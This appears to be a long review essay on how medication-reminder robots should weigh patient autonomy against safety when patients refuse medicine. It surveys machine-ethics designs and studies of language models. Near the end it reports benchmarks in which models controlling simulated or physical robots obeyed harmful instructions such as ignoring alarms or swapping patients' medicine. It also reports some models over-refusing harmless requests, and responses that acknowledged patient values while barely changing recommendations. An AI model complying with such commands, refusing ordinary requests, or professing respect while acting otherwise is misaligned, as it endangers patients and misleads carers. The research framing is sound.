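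The Andersons scored notifying a supervisor as a serious violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that it isn't a violation at all. They looked for a justification in Buchanan and Brock's book, which the Andersons had relied on, and found only those two writers' expert opinion.

They start from the idea that people act for reasons. An action has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which they call an action plan. One person violates another's autonomy if his plan interferes with hers, usually through coercion, injury or death. They call this wrong because someone who takes his reasons to justify an action must accept that those reasons justify it for anyone in the same position. Rules for everyone have to be compatible, so a plan that blocks other people's plans can't be such a rule.

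For example, suppose a woman plans to cross the road once no cars are coming. If the road is clear and a stranger pulls her back, he violates her autonomy. If a car is coming and she can't hear him shout, he can pull her back without violating it, because she planned to cross only when the road was clear.

Suppose she refuses a tablet and the robot tells a nurse. She planned to leave the tablet, and she has left it. She may prefer that the nurse not know, but Hooker and Kim say that a preference isn't an action plan. If she also planned not to tell the nurse herself, she has kept to that plan too.

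A report can interfere with a resident's plans if it leads someone to take something away from her. Hooker and Kim allow for this, but argue that informed consent given beforehand removes the violation. For example, a care home might let residents go into town alone in the afternoon unless the nurse hears that they have refused their morning heart tablet. The robot's rule is to tell the nurse if a resident who has agreed to such reports hasn't taken the tablet.

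| The resident's situation | Her plan for the afternoon | Does the robot report? | Does the report block her plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She took the tablet | Go into town | No | No |
| She refused it and never agreed to reports | Go into town | No | No |
| She refused it, having agreed to reports | Go into town only if she has taken the tablet | Yes | No |

The main step is in the last row, where the woman understood and accepted the rule, so any coherent plan she makes for the afternoon is already conditional on her having taken the tablet. The robot therefore reports her only on days when, by her own plan, she wasn't going out. If the home stopped requiring consent, the robot would also report the woman in the middle row and spoil an outing she had never agreed to risk.

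Hooker and Kim's approach implies that the robot should report a refused painkiller, while the Andersons' ethicists said it shouldn't. One of Hooker and Kim's other principles requires an agent to choose whichever permissible action can be expected to do the most good. They assume that a report does more good than silence, because the medicine would make the patient more comfortable. But this result depends on ignoring the patient's annoyance and loss of trust.

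Their argument does improve the debate because it requires critics to say what a report stops someone from doing. If a report doesn't stop the person from doing anything, the objection has to rest on something other than interference.

### Wrongs that don't block a plan

If a report wrongs the person, the most obvious reason is that it breaches her confidentiality. A doctor who chats about a patient's tablets at a dinner party wrongs her even if he doesn't interfere with any of her plans. Hooker and Kim could accept this, since respect for autonomy is only one of their tests.

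Another of their tests is whether the reasons for an action would still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Lying for convenience fails because nobody would believe the lies. Hooker and Kim simply assume that notifying a supervisor passes, but it might not. If robots reported every refusal, patients would learn to hide the tablet in a pocket, and the reports would stop being reliable. Marie already tells her nurse she walks more than she does. Patients would have less reason to hide things under a narrower rule that the robot tells only the prescriber, and only about dangerous omissions.

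Reporting also reduces a person's privacy at home. Sorell and Draper argue that privacy supports autonomy because people can discover their own limits when nobody is watching. Suppose a woman decides to skip her blood-pressure tablet for a week to see whether her dizziness stops, and then tell her doctor. That is an action plan even by Hooker and Kim's definition. If the robot reports her on the second day, she can't finish the plan as she intended, because her doctor already knows. She can still explain her reasons, but only after he has raised the subject.

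Draper and Sorell don't think a robot is necessarily worse for privacy than a person. A human carer can't help noticing and judging things, and some carers gossip. A robot isn't curious, so the privacy risk depends on who can access its data. Draper and Sorell would let the older person decide who can, and they don't think a nurse should check a patient's word against the robot's record without permission. Patients with robots would then be as free to mislead their doctors as everyone else is. A paid carer in one of the Dutch groups was pleased that patients might not have that freedom, saying "They cannot cheat, right?"

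A patient may also fear what a report might lead to. In Hooker and Kim's basic case the report has no such consequences, but a real patient may not know that. She may swallow the tablet because she believes that three reports will put her in a nursing home. If she is right, the threat is a restriction and needs her informed consent; otherwise, she is deciding based on false information. Either way, the people running the service should tell her beforehand what a report can and can't lead to.

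Her fear may be realistic. In a third scenario, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and doesn't want his robot to alert anyone. A British paid carer thought Louis should be told that without alerts "we can't support you staying at home any more". Another participant, an informal carer, wanted users to sign an agreement to have the robot instead of going into a care home.

Consent on those terms is doubtful. Hooker and Kim say that staff should talk the matter through with the patient instead of just handing her paperwork, and that she must have realistic alternatives to agreeing. If her only alternative is a care home she dreads, her signature doesn't give the kind of consent their argument requires.

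Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, are more willing to attach conditions. They argue that taking a robot away from someone who won't cooperate falls short of coercion if its goals are reasonable and she understood them in advance. They compare this to accepting a car on condition that you give the neighbours lifts. The comparison is fair if she can do without the robot, but less convincing if it brings her water or if losing it means moving out. They also suggest dividing the work among several simpler devices, which would help because she could refuse the one that reports and keep the one that fetches things.

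Withdrawn consent is a harder case for Hooker and Kim. Their rule applies if the patient "has given informed consent", and it doesn't cover a change of mind. Taken literally, the rule would let a form she signed in March justify a report in October, even after months of objections. But if consent has to be current, she can cancel it by saying "don't tell the nurse" as she pushes the tablet away, and the robot then can't report the kind of refusal she had agreed it could report.

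Someone who has stopped taking her medicine during past episodes of depression could ask, while well, that any withdrawal of her consent to reports take effect only after she has spoken to her nurse. Nobody should impose that delay on a capable person who hasn't chosen it. When she does withdraw consent, the supervisor needs to know that reports have stopped, or he will assume she is taking all her medicine.

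### Should autonomy outrank safety?

In their 2014 framework for ACCOMPANY, Sorell and Draper name six values for a care robot: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these values conflict, autonomy should normally take priority.

They argue that old people are adults with lives of their own. A forgetful or disabled person of 45 is allowed to make her own mistakes, so treating an 80-year-old differently requires a reason other than her age. Putting safety first would also permit almost endless interference, because so much of what a frail person does carries some risk. She is entitled to choose a week of bruises over staying in her chair.

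They make exceptions for serious harm. A robot shouldn't obey a user who tells it to drop him from a balcony, since it can't normally tell whether he is competent to ask. Sometimes it should report a fall against the person's wishes. But they set a high threshold for major harm. Their framework is also for people with nearly full cognitive abilities, so it doesn't settle what to do about someone who is confused every evening.

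The researchers used the 21 focus groups to test whether other people shared this ranking. Nine groups consisted of 55 older people aged 62 to 95, six of 30 informal carers, including relatives and friends, and six of 38 paid carers. Local facilitators used the same scenarios and question guide everywhere. The researchers then coded the transcripts for the six values and for new themes. Most participants came from panels that ACCOMPANY had already set up, and the scenarios were written to bring out conflicts between the values, so it isn't surprising that people talked about these values.

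Participants tended to put autonomy first. "If they say no it should be no," said an older person in France. They made an exception for Louis, who had once lain on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection. In all the groups, the prevailing view was that the robot should call for help after a bad fall even if he objected. He could have some time to get up, perhaps ten minutes, and could choose whom it called, but he couldn't refuse the call altogether.

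Draper and Sorell conclude from this that a robot should also raise the alarm when missed medicines become a significant threat to safety. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person who refuses a tablet has made a choice, unlike someone who has fallen and can't get up. A fall is more like not responding to a reminder. The scenarios also didn't include a competent person refusing a medicine. Marie was glad of her antibiotic reminders and resisted only the walking and the leg stool.

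### Who should hear about it

Older participants mostly accepted that a nurse or doctor could see what the robot recorded, but disagreed more about whether relatives should. One asked why Louis's daughters-in-law needed his blood-pressure readings when his doctor already had them. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, were surprised that the older people's groups were the most open to monitoring, since they would be the ones watched. One older participant, however, called the recording "unethical", and some paid carers worried that the robot would monitor them too.

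Even people who wanted to involve the family disagreed about whom to involve. Louis's daughters-in-law cook, clean and do his laundry, but several participants thought that only his sons should step in, because they were blood relatives. A robot that reports to the "next of kin" by default would favour one of these views without anyone noticing, so it would be better to ask Louis whom he wants involved.

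Relatives also have interests. After Louis's infection, his daughters-in-law took turns staying with him, and one older participant in Birmingham thought he owed them something in return. Jenkins and Draper agree that carers' interests should sometimes take priority, and that limiting a person's autonomy now may protect it later. Sorell and Draper put the burden of proof on the carers.

Suppose a daughter will have to sit up all night if her mother skips a heart tablet. The daughter has a good reason to tell her mother this, and perhaps to say that she can't keep doing it, but she can say so without the robot reporting every refusal to her. The case for telling the daughter is stronger if her mother relies on her to respond in an emergency, because she can't respond to an emergency she doesn't know about.

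A companion robot raises a further problem, because a patient may tell it things she wouldn't tell a nurse. She might say "I've stopped taking those" as she would to a friend, without realizing that the robot may report it as a refusal. Jenkins and Draper accept that reporting could damage her trust, but they think safety should come before companionship. At the least, she should know which remarks the robot may pass on before she confides in it.

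A British paid carer suggested that the nurse and the patient look at a printout of the record together. The carer thought this would be less intrusive than having the robot announce that the patient had ignored it three times. It would also let the patient explain the refusals herself, but it would be too slow if she can't safely go without the drug until the nurse's next visit.

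## What other decision methods have been built, and how did they behave?

Giving the nurse and patient a printout of refusals to discuss works only for refusals that can wait until the nurse's visit, so a robot needs a way to tell which ones can. The Andersons used a principle learned from ethicists' judgements. Other designers have tried written rules with exceptions, models of the patient's values, and large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots).

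### A robot that may bend its rules

Ramanayake and Nallur built a simulated medication robot with an ethical governor, a software layer that checks the robot's possible actions before it carries one out. The governor starts from two rules. The robot must not disobey the resident, and it must report to a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine.

Applied strictly, the second rule would send the care worker a message about every painkiller left on a table. The governor can therefore break a rule in some circumstances, which Ramanayake and Nallur call pro-social rule bending. It assesses each possible action in four steps:

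1. It checks whether the action would break a rule.
2. It scores the action for the resident's wellbeing and autonomy.
3. It looks up the three most similar cases in a store of past judgements. A care practitioner with more than ten years' experience had judged whether the action was acceptable in each case, and which value that judgement was meant to protect. Closer matches count for more.
4. It compares the scores with limits set by the robot's "character", which consists of three adjustable settings: concern for autonomy, concern for wellbeing, and tolerance of risk.

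Recording a missed dose without reporting it breaks the reporting rule. If the practitioner's judgements favour only recording it, to protect the resident's autonomy, the governor allows this only if the autonomy score is high enough, the wellbeing score is not too low, and the risk is tolerable. The governor can also block an action that the rules permit if the practitioner's judgements oppose it and it fails these limits.

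The limits depend on the settings. With a wellbeing setting of *C* out of 10, the lowest acceptable wellbeing score is (*C* − 10)/10. A robot set to 0 accepts even the worst possible score, −1, while one set to 4 accepts nothing below −0.6.

### Six cases and four characters

In every run of the simulation, the resident keeps snoozing and acknowledging reminders without taking the medicine, until the robot stops or the run ends. Ramanayake and Nallur varied how much the medicine mattered and whether the resident had already missed two doses. Their examples are a painkiller for low impact, blood-pressure medicine for medium and insulin for high. They tried four characters, which can be described like this:

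- Cautious autonomy: strong concern for autonomy, very little tolerance of risk.
- Bold autonomy: strong concern for autonomy, high tolerance of risk.
- Moderate: some concern for both values, leaning towards autonomy, and some tolerance of risk.
- Wellbeing: strong concern for wellbeing, high tolerance of risk.

In the table, "report at once" means the robot reported as soon as the resident failed to take the medicine after acknowledging a reminder.

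| Impact | Doses already missed | Practitioner's judgement | Cautious autonomy | Bold autonomy | Moderate | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | Record | Keep reminding | Remind, then record | Remind, then record | Remind, then report |
| Medium | 0 | Report, but not at once | Remind, then report | Remind, then report | Remind, then report | Report at once |
| High | 0 | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once |
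| Low | 2 | Record | Keep reminding | Remind, then record | Keep reminding | Report at once |
| Medium | 2 | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once |
| High | 2 | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once |

All four characters reported immediately in both high-impact cases, because the practitioner's judgement agreed with the rule and gave them no reason to depart from it. This is a useful safeguard, since a care home can't accidentally turn off reports about missed insulin by setting the robot to favour autonomy. But it also means that a capable resident who has carefully decided against insulin can't get a different response by choosing that setting.

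The characters differed most over the painkiller. The cautious autonomy robot was designed to have a strong concern for autonomy, but it behaved worst, at least from the resident's point of view. It ruled out recording as too risky and reporting as too intrusive, so it kept reminding the resident until the run ended.

The autonomy penalty grows by 0.1 with each follow-up, so the seventh scores −0.7, the same as a report, and the tenth scores −1, the same as physical restraint. The runs lasted at most 29 steps, with pauses after each snooze, so the penalty had little time to build up.

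Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings averaged 4.1. One ethicist gave the moderate robot a 2, the only rating below 3, for continuing to remind the resident about a painkiller after two missed doses. The same ethicist gave the cautious autonomy robot a 3 for the same behaviour.

The ratings differ because the ethicists took each robot's character into account. When the resident had missed two doses of blood-pressure medicine, all four robots reported it immediately. One ethicist gave both autonomy robots a 3, explaining that robots with such an extreme character should have put autonomy first, even against the practitioner's judgement. The wellbeing robot got a 5 for an identical report. A high rating may therefore mean only that the robot acted in character, which would do little to reassure a resident who dislikes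 that character.

### Where the scores come from

The wellbeing score comes from a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that starts here at −1. The governor takes the score at the curve's peak, which is:

wellbeing = −1 + (α − 1)β

The shape α depends on the medicine's impact, ε, which is 1, 2 or 3:

α = 1.325ε² − 9.475ε + 18.15

This gives 10 for low impact, 4.5 for medium and 1.65 for high. The scale β shrinks as the number of missed doses, *n*, grows:

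β = e^(−2.65 − *n*/2) + 0.01

If the robot only records a first missed dose, *n* is 1 and β is about 0.053. For a painkiller, the wellbeing score for recording is then −1 + 9 × 0.053, or about −0.52, and the score for reporting is about +0.52. The software looks for the peak in steps of 0.05, so its values differ slightly from these. For autonomy, recording scores 0.5 and reporting scores −0.7.

| Impact of first missed dose | Wellbeing if recorded | Wellbeing if reported | Sum for recording | Sum for reporting |
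|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.52 | 0.52 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Medium | −0.82 | 0.82 | −0.32 | 0.12 |
| High | −0.97 | 0.97 | −0.47 | 0.27 |

If the two scores are added, recording is the better choice for the painkiller and reporting is the better choice for the other two. The sum is only an illustration, because the governor compares each score with a limit and never adds them, but it shows more clearly how much depends on the chosen numbers.

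If the loss of autonomy from reporting were set at 0.5 instead of 0.7, reporting would come out ahead for the refused painkiller too. The lower figure is no less reasonable. A resident who likes the care worker might put the loss at 0.1, and one who fears a move to a nursing home might put it at 1.

The wellbeing formula looks more scientific than it is. A quadratic can always be fitted through three chosen points, so the decimals in the formula for α add no information beyond the choice of 10, 4.5 and 1.65. Ramanayake and Nallur picked the parameters so that wellbeing would fall as the impact and the number of missed doses rose. That gets the direction right but doesn't establish that three missed painkillers (−0.77) are nearly as bad as one missed blood-pressure tablet (−0.82).

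The plus sign for reporting is also generous, because it assumes every report works. Let *w* be the size of the wellbeing score and *p* the chance that a report leads to the good outcome. If a failed report leaves the resident as badly off as a log entry would, the expected wellbeing from reporting is (2*p* − 1)*w*. On the simple sum, reporting is better only if *p* exceeds 0.6/*w*, which is 74% for the blood-pressure tablet and 62% for insulin. In a care home where nobody reads messages at night, the chance that a night-time report works would be below both figures.

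Ramanayake and Nallur say they deliberately simplified the simulation and a real robot would need more accurate models of wellbeing. They also think rules, scores and past judgements can make up for each other's faults. The painkiller case supports this view to some extent. After two missed doses, the simple sum would favour a report, but the practitioner would only record the refusal, as the bold autonomy robot did.

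A problem that is harder to fix is that one set of character settings has to cover every medicine. Someone might not mind the care worker hearing about a refused painkiller but want a refused antidepressant kept private. The autonomy setting can only keep both refusals private or report both. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that these settings can't produce some combinations of behaviour. A care home can also edit the stored judgements, which is more precise, but staff then have to write exceptions one at a time.

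### Rules with "unless" clauses

A care home could write its exceptions as rules that everyone can read. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) does this for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. The robot has nine rules, each with a default and sometimes a list of exceptions. If several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one on the list.

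One rule covers exercise sessions. When the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. If she has done too few repetitions, it encourages her to finish. If it has already encouraged her, it uses its screen to ask how she is and what she would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it tells her the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

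The rule doesn't let the robot encourage the patient repeatedly. After one attempt, the robot has to ask her something, which would have spared the simulated resident a lot of reminders. The robot also tells the patient what is happening when it calls the nurse.

None of the nine rules covers refused medicine, but a version for a daily heart drug might read like this:

1. If she refuses, record it.
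2. Unless the robot hasn't asked why, in which case ask.
3. Unless the missed dose could harm her before the next visit, in which case tell her and report it.
4. Unless her doctor has already accepted this refusal, in which case record it.

The fourth line covers the man whose doctor had accepted his religious refusal, and whom the Andersons' robot would have reported every morning. Swapping the third and fourth lines would bring back the daily reports. With the lines in the order shown, the robot makes no report even if he is suddenly confused and feverish, so the rule needs a fifth line about new symptoms. A doctor could spot this gap by reading the rule, but only if it occurs to her that he might develop a fever.

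De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real robot. It followed the rules with negligible delay, and developers could add or remove rules without rebuilding it. The tests show that software can enforce such rules, but not whether the rules are good for patients. For that, the team relied on feedback from experts.

### Learning one person's values

Misselhorn wants the robot to adapt to its user without anyone having to write rules for that person. In her hybrid system, designers fix the list of values in advance and the robot learns how much each one matters to the user.

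She would gather the values from interviews and organise them using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of the capabilities people need to live well, such as bodily health and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. Designers would then write scenarios in which these values conflict. For example, someone who worries about her health may want the system to send her medical readings to a hospital constantly, while someone who values her privacy may object.

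When the robot arrives, the user works through a series of these scenarios, and the robot builds a profile of her values from her answers. It intrudes less on a user who ranks autonomy high and isn't very worried about her health. She can keep telling the robot whether its decisions were right, and it updates her profile in response.

A profile built from a patient's choices in imagined scenarios would be a better basis than a designer's guess for estimating how much a report would harm her. But those choices are weaker evidence than her answer about a particular tablet. A woman may choose privacy over health when she imagines readings going to a hospital, and still want her nurse to know if she stops taking her anti-seizure drug. The profile is a reasonable starting point when nobody has asked her about the drug, but once she has answered, the robot should follow her answer.

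Constant updating also means that if a woman slowly becomes depressed and marks every reminder as unwelcome, the robot will learn to leave her alone just as she needs more attention. A fixed rule might annoy her more, but it wouldn't change as she became depressed. To catch this problem, the robot could keep her earlier profile and show any large change to her, and perhaps to a clinician she has chosen.

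Misselhorn restricts the system to people who live at home and have no cognitive impairment, so it doesn't cover the man who is confused every evening. It considers only the user's values, not those of relatives or carers, because a capable adult should decide how her own home works. Nobody had built the system when Misselhorn described it, so there is no behaviour to report.

### Being left alone and being able to decide

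A value profile shows how much someone cares about autonomy, but not how autonomous a particular refusal is. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, address this by dividing autonomy in two. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference, and positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice. Their program scores both from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

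positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Negative autonomy is a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity. The program estimates how each action would change the six ingredients of autonomy, including these three, then combines the resulting autonomy score with scores for other moral goals, such as preventing harm.

In an invented example, a woman refuses a tablet because of a false rumour, so she scores 0.3 for information. She scores 0.9 for cognitive functioning and 0.8 for reflection. A good explanation would raise her information score to 0.9, but listening to it would reduce her negative autonomy from 1 to 0.9, and a report would reduce her negative autonomy to 0.8. Her neighbour refuses the same tablet but already knows the facts and scores 0.9 for information.

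| Resulting autonomy | Robot leaves her alone | Robot explains | Robot reports and a nurse explains | Robot reports and nobody follows up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She believes the rumour | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Her neighbour knows the facts | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The model recommends explaining the tablet to the misinformed woman and leaving her neighbour alone. It also gives a report no value for the woman's autonomy unless somebody acts on it. The Andersons' scores couldn't produce these results, because the Andersons scored every attempt to change a patient's mind as a loss of autonomy.

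However, multiplying the scores gives ordinary people a low result. Someone who scores a fairly high 0.8 on each of information, cognitive functioning and reflection gets only 0.51 for positive autonomy. But in law, a capable person's refusal counts in full, even if they didn't reflect on it very deeply.

Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 lecture popularised the distinction between positive and negative freedom, feared that people in power would use the idea of positive freedom to coerce others in the name of what those others would choose if they were wiser. Pontier and colleagues accept that medical staff use positive autonomy as an argument against following patients' immediate wishes, but insist that positive autonomy isn't the same as choosing what is healthy, since a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion after careful reflection. Still, *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy*, which presents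 the same model, suggests using it when a robot needs to limit someone's negative autonomy to encourage a healthier choice, though a patient might reasonably question who decided that the healthier choice was the freer one.

The program reached the same conclusions as medical ethicists in six cases, and the same decisions as Dutch judges in a number of legal cases. In some of the legal cases, coercion seemed justified because a short-term loss of freedom would help the person decide better later. The formulas can therefore reproduce human verdicts, but it doesn't follow that a robot could estimate someone's level of reflection from a conversation at breakfast. A judge hears evidence from several people before restricting anyone's freedom.

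*METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes a hospital advice program that also combines many details of a case, but learns how much each should count. In its network, for example, a patient's decision-making capacity strengthens the reason for following her wishes. A process modelled on evolution adjusts the connections until the program's recommendations come close to those of human ethicists. With only 69 cases to learn from, its recommendations agreed with the ethicists' on 92% of the training cases and 75% of those held back for testing.

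In one example, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. The program's score rises steeply because the benefit is large, then falls as the program takes her capacity into account. It finally recommends not treating her, which is right under the rules that human carers follow. But the 75% figure means that about one recommendation in four was wrong by the ethicists' standards. At that rate, a robot that brings tablets four times a day would give a lot of bad advice.

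### When the robot declines an instruction

All these methods deal with a person who refuses what the robot offers, but sometimes the robot itself has to decline an instruction, such as when a woman tells it "Don't tell the nurse" or her daughter tells it to hide the tablet in some jam. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) set out when a machine may do this. They argue that it must always give its reasons and that people should be able to overrule it in some cases.

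Whether a person can overrule the robot depends on why the robot declined. She can't overrule it if the task is impossible or would endanger other people. She can if the task is dangerous only to her, or if the robot classifies the task as unethical, antisocial or illegal, although she must then accept liability. If the robot's reason is to protect itself from damage or to work more efficiently, she can overrule it only in an emergency.

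Under this scheme, a robot that insists on reporting the woman's refusal for her own safety should defer to her if she understands and accepts the danger. This protects her choice more strongly than the methods of the Andersons or Ramanayake and Nallur do. Her daughter can't use the same exception to have the robot put the tablet in the jam, because the daughter would be giving the order but wouldn't be the person at risk.

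Slavkovik and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about danger to the user. One of their examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" while a car is running a red light. They say the owner should not be able to overrule the dog, although the danger is mainly to the owner. We can probably reconcile this with their general rule by asking what the owner knows. The owner hasn't accepted the risk of the car, just as the man in Mill's example hasn't accepted the risk of the unsafe bridge. A woman who has discussed her heart drug with her doctor presumably knows the risk of refusing it.

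Slavkovik and colleagues proposed the scheme but didn't test it on a robot. It assumes that the machine can tell who is giving an order and whether that person has the authority to give it. That may be the hardest part when a patient, a daughter and a visiting carer are all talking at once.

### Language models on patient autonomy

*Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) compares a robot that uses a language model with one that listens for keywords. In 90 spoken trials, the language-model robot succeeded 93.3% of the time and the keyword robot 48.9%. The keyword robot failed on all indirect requests, such as "I'm thirsty". People also refuse medicine indirectly, with "Maybe later" or "Those things make my head swim", so a language model could help a robot tell a refusal from a postponement.

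A robot that understands the remark must still decide what to do. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu (2025) tested whether models would make the same decisions about patient autonomy as doctors. The test had 44 invented cases with yes-or-no answers, including seven on refusing treatment. In one, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attack has chest pain but refuses all help from the ambulance crew. He is distressed but knows who and where he is. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital.

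Five doctors answered every case, and Mugu compared their majority answer with those of three models. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Agreed with doctors at first | Kappa at first | Agreed after new prompts | Kappa after new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (version 4o) | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
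| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

Mugu kept revising the prompts on the same 44 cases until further changes removed no more disagreements, so the improvement might have been smaller on new cases. Some of the rewording also nearly gave away the answer. Gemini said yes when asked whether a surgeon could operate on an injured nine-year-old whose teacher had brought her to hospital, but no when the revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". A robot at someone's bedside wouldn't have a researcher to notice that consent was the issue and reword the question.

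Those models are now several generations old. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested 12 newer models on 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable answers. They asked each model about each dilemma ten times and compared the answers with those of 25 American doctors.

The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same answer. Each model usually gave the same answer every time a case was repeated, even on the cases that split the doctors. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among the doctors. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group.

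Consistency, though usually good in a machine, has a drawback here. When doctors split evenly over a refusal, a patient who dislikes one doctor's answer may find another who disagrees, but if one model runs in 10,000 homes, everyone gets the same side of the argument. The exact weights are less certain than the general pattern, because the weights shifted when other doctors relabelled which values each answer served. The dilemmas also made it hard to put off a decision, which a care robot can often do by asking a nurse.

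Telling a model what a patient wants may change its treatment recommendations less than its responses suggest. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements of patients' values to two medical cases and gave them to four models. The responses acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the recommended treatment shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of aggressiveness.

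Statements about wanting to make one's own decisions had the least effect. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a woman who wants to decide for herself hasn't said which treatment she prefers. The study is also very small, with two cases and one answer to each version. Still, a gap between what a care robot says and what it recommends would be a serious problem. The robot could sound respectful by saying "I understand that this is your choice", then send the same report it would have sent otherwise.

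*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) found that in health conversations, language models typically respected people's autonomy but rarely involved them in the discussion. A robot that did the same might politely accept a "no" without asking why, and so not learn that the person refused because of dizziness.

### Language models in control of a robot

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 models plan the actions of a simulated robot in a room with three patients. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. On average, the models responded unethically to 54% of these instructions. The median was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for models that anyone can download. Newer models generally did better, but models with extra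 medical training were no safer overall.

Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each instruction as a harmless one to check whether the safer models were just refusing everything. Most models did well, wrongly refusing 12% of the harmless versions on average. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly helped the worst models only slightly, and it made one small medical model refuse 96% of harmless requests.

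A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still comply with them when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), six models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when they controlled a physical robot.

These 2026 tests cover situations where people tell a robot to do harm. None of Nakao and Takemoto's nine categories involves a patient refusing treatment. A model that passes by refusing to push a patient out of bed could still message her daughter about every missed vitamin. A more relevant test would have the same patient say "no" to a painkiller, "not now" to levodopa and "I had that yesterday" to methotrexate, and check both what the robot said and whom it contacted.

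### Comparing the methods

| Method | Predictability | Explanation | Adjustment to the person | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Andersons' learned principle | High once people set the scores | The clause that applied and the cases behind it | Only through the scores | Agreement with ethicists; demonstration robots |
| Ramanayake and Nallur's rule bending | Fairly high, but depends on the stored cases | Rules broken, scores and similar cases | Three settings and editable cases | Simulated resident; two ethicists |
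| De Sanctis and colleagues' rules | High | The exception that applied | Someone must edit the rules | Simulation and a real robot |
| Misselhorn's value profile | Changes as the robot learns | The person's ranking of values | Central to the design | None, as nobody had built it |
| Pontier and colleagues' two kinds of autonomy | High once people set the scores | The score for each ingredient | New scores for each person and choice | Matches with ethicists and judges |
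| Language models | Often consistent, but hard to foresee in new cases | Fluent reasons that may not match the decision | Can respond to anything the person says | Written cases, simulations and physical robots |

Explanation matters more here than in many other uses of AI, because the person may want to object. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue for logical rules partly because people can read and correct them. A person can dispute a specific reason more easily than a wellbeing score of −0.82. If a robot tells a woman, "I messaged your doctor because you've refused this tablet three days running", she can reply that she took Tuesday's dose at her sister's house.

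Language models are much better at conversation than readable rules, however, so a sensible design might combine the two. A language model would work out what the person means and ask about her reasons, while a short list of rules, agreed with her and her doctor, would determine whether the robot reports a refusal. The doctor could check the rules in advance. The design would be weakest where the model passes its interpretation to the rules. If the model interpreted "not now" as "no", the robot would follow the rules correctly but report a refusal that never happened. The robot could reduce this risk by repeating back what it understood before acting on it.

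Nobody has shown how any of these methods works when people refuse their own medicine week after week. Ramanayake and Nallur's resident was simulated and never changed its behaviour or got angry. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) came closer to real use with a medication robot for dementia care that gives more help as a person needs it, but healthy adults and other people involved in dementia care evaluated it. Volunteers like these can judge whether a robot's prompts are clear, but they have little reason to refuse medicine in a demonstration and don't have to live with the consequences of being reported to a supervisor.

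## What do patients, carers and the public want the robot to do?

Designers of medication robots have mostly decided for themselves how much a reminder or a report would bother someone. Other researchers have asked patients, carers and the public, though usually about an invented patient. People generally want the robot to respect a refusal in the end, but many want it to try again first. People disagree about whom it should tell.

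### Force from a nurse or a robot

The largest set of experiments tests the extreme case, forced medication. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, asked people to judge a story set in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine, and the chief physician has told a nurse, Lena, that the patient must take it. Lena knows from experience that the patient could do without it. She either forces the patient to take it or defies the physician and leaves the patient alone. In other versions, Lena is a robot and relies on a database instead of experience.

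The researchers first read 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes the version in which a robot uses force. The residents, aged 69 to 97, most commonly reacted with aversion and fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened. Many focused so intently on this loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. A few who needed the most care were less troubled and "supposed they would get used to anything".

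Residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would have been better. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human because they could ask her to explain her reasons, and she could query the order with the doctor. An 85-year-old man said he trusted another person more, as "a mammal like me". Two-thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did.

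These interviews took place in 2017 and 2018. A robot with a language model could now explain an order at length, which would address part of the complaint. But the residents also wanted someone who could challenge the doctor and take responsibility, and the ability to explain more doesn't provide that.

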